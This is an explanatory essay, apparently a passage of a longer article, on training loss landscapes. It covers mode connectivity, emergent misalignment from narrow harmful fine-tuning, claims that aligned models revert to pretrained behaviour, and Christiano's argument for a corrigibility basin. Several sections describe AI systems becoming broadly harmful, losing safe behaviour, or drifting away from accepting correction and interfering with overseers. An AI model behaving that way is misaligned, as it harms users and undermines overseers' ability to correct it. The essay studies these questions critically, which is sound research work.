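Farid notes that nobody has measured which of these laws holds during a language model's pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. The exponential law and the power law could be hard to tell apart there, because no model can predict text perfectly and so the loss never gets close to zero. If a barrier is low compared with the loss at the minimum, (1 + ΔL/L₁)^−m is close to exp(−mΔL/L₁), so the power law also looks exponential in the barrier height. A good test would therefore compare minima with different losses as well as different barriers.

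### Why isolated wells are a misleading picture

At a minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each of 20 directions curved up or down at random, only about one level point in a million would be a minimum. Real curvatures are not random, but the studies that Farid reviews found far more saddles than minima in high-dimensional loss surfaces. A long plateau in training may therefore be a slow passage near a saddle.

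Training may not settle on a valley floor either. As in the double well, a floor is linearly stable only if its largest curvature h is below 2/η. According to Farid, several studies found that when a network trains on all its data at once, the largest curvature rises to about this limit and stays there while the loss keeps falling. In Farid's own small transformer, several curvatures were 5 to 14 percent above the limit, but the loss did not diverge.

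Separate minima may also belong to the same valley. Consider a network with two weights and the loss

L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)²/4.

Along the line y = 0, the loss is the familiar double well, with a barrier of height 1/4 between x = −1 and x = 1. But the loss is zero everywhere on the circle x² + y² = 1, so the weights can move from one minimum to the other without raising the loss. Researchers speak of mode connectivity if some low-loss path joins two trained networks, and of linear mode connectivity if the straight line between them has low loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls "local optima" a misnomer for such connected solutions.

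These paths are harder to find in practice than in this example. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that one earlier method worked only for networks with similar weights and another was unreliable, and it introduces a method for networks trained from different random seeds. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used this method to join two small models that had separately learned addition modulo 97. Along the whole path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85 percent. Ten repetitions gave similar results. The paper conjectures that all the low-loss weights for this task form a single connected region. Connecting a few pairs cannot prove this, and modular addition is much simpler than language.

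*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) attributes some of this connectedness to symmetry. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out of it leaves every output unchanged, so every solution lies on a curve of equivalent ones. Reordering the units in a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. A straight line between two orderings can cross a high barrier even though both networks compute the same function, so researchers often match up the units before testing for linear connectivity.

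A low-loss path can also join networks that behave differently. The loss measures only their performance on the training data, so they may give different answers to questions that the data do not cover. A model could therefore lose a behaviour without crossing a barrier. As long as the data stay the same, this drift should be slow, because in Xie and colleagues' theory there is almost no noise in flat directions. But fine-tuning on new data changes the landscape, much as tilting the double well does, and can tilt a valley floor that used to be level. The model can then move down the new slope without relying on noise.

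### Narrow and general misalignment

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become harmful in general. Both solutions fit the training data, but in emergent misalignment the model learns the general one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that this happens because the general solution is easier to learn. According to the summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that a generally misaligned solution consistently achieves lower loss on the narrow data.

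A lower loss would help explain why training finds the general solution, and it also has some bearing on stability. If a single saddle point separates two minima, the barrier to leaving the lower one is higher, so further training on the same data should favour it, unless it is much sharper. A direct test of stability would force a model into the narrow solution with an added constraint, then remove the constraint and check whether further training makes the misalignment general. Efficiency is a separate quantity that measures how far the loss falls for a given change in the weights.

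None of this shows that general misalignment would survive training on other data. A small amount of benign fine-tuning can undo it, so its basin, if it has one, exists only while training includes the harmful data.

The misalignment may also be less general than its name suggests. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied 12 combinations of six open models and four harmful data sets. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer harmfully, and measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models' answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

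The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts, which removes much of the variation, and they report the layer with the strongest correlation. Many other layers also showed the correlation, so choosing the layer did not create it.

Li and colleagues also compared the directions in which different data sets had shifted the models' activations. In the Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made the model more misaligned. Rewriting a data set in another format while keeping its content reduced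 the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average.

These results are evidence against the idea that all harmful data lead to a single basin of general misalignment. They are compatible with the finding of Soligo, Turner and colleagues, because the broader solution could still have a lower loss than the narrow one for each data set. Li and colleagues did not test whether any of these solutions persist through further training.

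### Do models spring back towards pretraining?

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text and then align it with a much smaller data set. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that an aligned model tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They define a model as elastic if training on a data set much smaller than the alignment data can bring it back close to where it was before alignment.

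Ji and colleagues' theorem treats the model as a program that compresses a pretraining set, an alignment set and a small third set together. As the third set grows, the model compresses the other two less well, and the effect on each is inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger than the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the two data sets to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

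The theorem does not establish that the pretrained model is an attractor. It assumes that the model fits all three data sets at once, whereas fine-tuning usually trains it only on the new data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues list as its main theoretical limitation. The fit to the pretraining data gets worse too, so the model fits both data sets less well, though the fit to the larger one worsens more slowly. When training stops, the model's weights stay where they are, whereas a stretched spring returns to its original length when released.

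Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved copies at three stages. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and almost 0.1. Ji and colleagues interpret this as resistance to alignment. But the later copies had already passed through the earlier stage, and it may be easier to return to familiar behaviour than to learn something new. The two directions also trained on different answers, and some answers are easier to predict than others.

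In the second kind of experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe conversation or negative reviews. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster before the decline slowed, and ended up lower. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining data.

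The models with more positive training fell faster and ended up lower than the others. Their higher starting scores could explain the faster fall. If every step removed a tenth of the distance to the same resting point, a model that started twice as far away would fall twice as fast, but it would never drop below the other one. The score therefore cannot fully describe a model's state, and the weights must have differed in some other way that made the behaviour easier to reverse.

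However, the opposite examples push the model in the same direction as the supposed pull of pretraining. The decline would also slow if the model had simply learned those examples. To separate the two explanations, one could fine-tune on data that favour neither the aligned nor the pretrained behaviour and measure which way the model's behaviour shifts. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the elasticity theory and extends it to individual training examples.

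### Stable in conversation, fragile in training

These experiments suggest that a model can behave very well in conversation and still lose that behaviour quickly in training. In a toy example, two models choose between a safe and a harmful reply, and both give the safe reply a logit 10 higher. At a temperature of 1, each model gives the harmful reply about once in 22,000 times. No one could tell the two models apart by talking to them, because their replies have identical probabilities.

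Suppose two models both prefer a safe reply to a harmful one by a logit gap of 10. In the first, the gap equals a single weight w, which is 10. In the second, the gap is 100w, and w is 0.1. Training both on harmful replies with a step size of 0.001 lowers the gap by about 0.001 per step in the first model and about 10 in the second, because the change is proportional to the square of the factor that multiplies w. The first model needs about 11,000 steps to lose its preference for the safe reply, and the second needs one.

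### The corrigibility basin

Some alignment researchers use "basin of attraction" for a process that involves neither tokens nor a fixed loss. One of them, Paul Christiano, argued in 2017 that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. An AI is corrigible, in the broad sense, if it helps people notice and correct its mistakes and stay in control of it. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes his central argument and discusses whether the same could be true of human values.

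Christiano observes that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If it has a distorted version of what its overseers want, its successors will probably inherit the distortion or add to it. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseers' preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly. It can know that its picture of those preferences is incomplete and that the overseers would want a better one. Each generation could therefore be closer than the last to what the overseers want.

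The state in this argument is the AI's dispositions, including its willingness to accept correction. Each time step is a round in which people correct the AI or build its successor. The update rule is the AI and its overseers working together, so it includes the overseers' ability to find and fix problems.

A toy version shows how much depends on that ability. Let e be the AI's distance from perfect corrigibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, new errors increase e by 20 percent, while the overseers remove up to half of it. They remove less if the AI cooperates less:

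e → e · (1 + 0.2 − 0.5(1 − e)).

An AI that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.255 and then to 0.211, approaching perfect corrigibility. One that starts at 0.7 moves away from it, because the boundary of the basin is at 0.6. If more capable AIs are harder to inspect, so that the overseers can remove at most a quarter of the distance instead of half, the boundary drops to 0.2. The AI at 0.3 then drifts away, even though its own dispositions have not changed.

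Christiano claims that corrigibility is stable and that its basin is broad. A perfectly corrigible AI might notice and repair small errors in itself, which would make perfect corrigibility stable. The basin is broad only if an AI with substantial flaws also helps to remove them. Some critics doubt that even perfect corrigibility is stable, because an AI that learns and reflects may come to understand its goals differently, and nobody knows how to keep its motivation the same when that happens.

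Another objection is that an AI can drift away from corrigibility in a huge number of ways, and the correction has to work for all of them. Defenders reply that a corrigible AI would want to fix any flaw its overseers would object to. Updates may also change the AI in relatively few ways. But the AI and its overseers can fix only the flaws they can detect. If a flaw affects the AI's idea of what counts as a correction, the AI could sincerely try to help and still make matters worse.

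Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that the basin is essentially an abstract description of how engineers improve a design by testing the AI, finding problems, understanding them and designing fixes. This process needs corrigibility because an AI without it would generally have incentives to interfere. On this view, much of the pull towards corrigibility must come from the engineers, and it weakens when their tests stop revealing problems or they no longer understand what they find.

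Evidence about token generation can't settle the dispute, because the weights stay fixed while a model writes. A model might accept correction in every conversation and still pass on a flaw when it helps to train a successor. Evidence about loss surfaces can't settle it either, because the data and the optimiser determine each step of ordinary fine-tuning, whereas Christiano's argument depends on the AI's contribution. Emergent misalignment suggests that a little training can change an AI's dispositions considerably, so the disturbances in each round may be large, but it doesn't show whether the AI and its overseers would correct them in the next round.

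A suitable experiment would start with several AIs that have small defects, known to the experimenters, in their willingness to accept correction. Each AI would help overseers train its successor for several rounds, while a control group of successors would be trained the same way without the AI's help. If there is a basin, the defects should shrink faster with the AI's help across a range of starting points, even when the overseers do not know what the defect is. Max Harms, who proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, says in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that essentially no empirical work has tested the idea.
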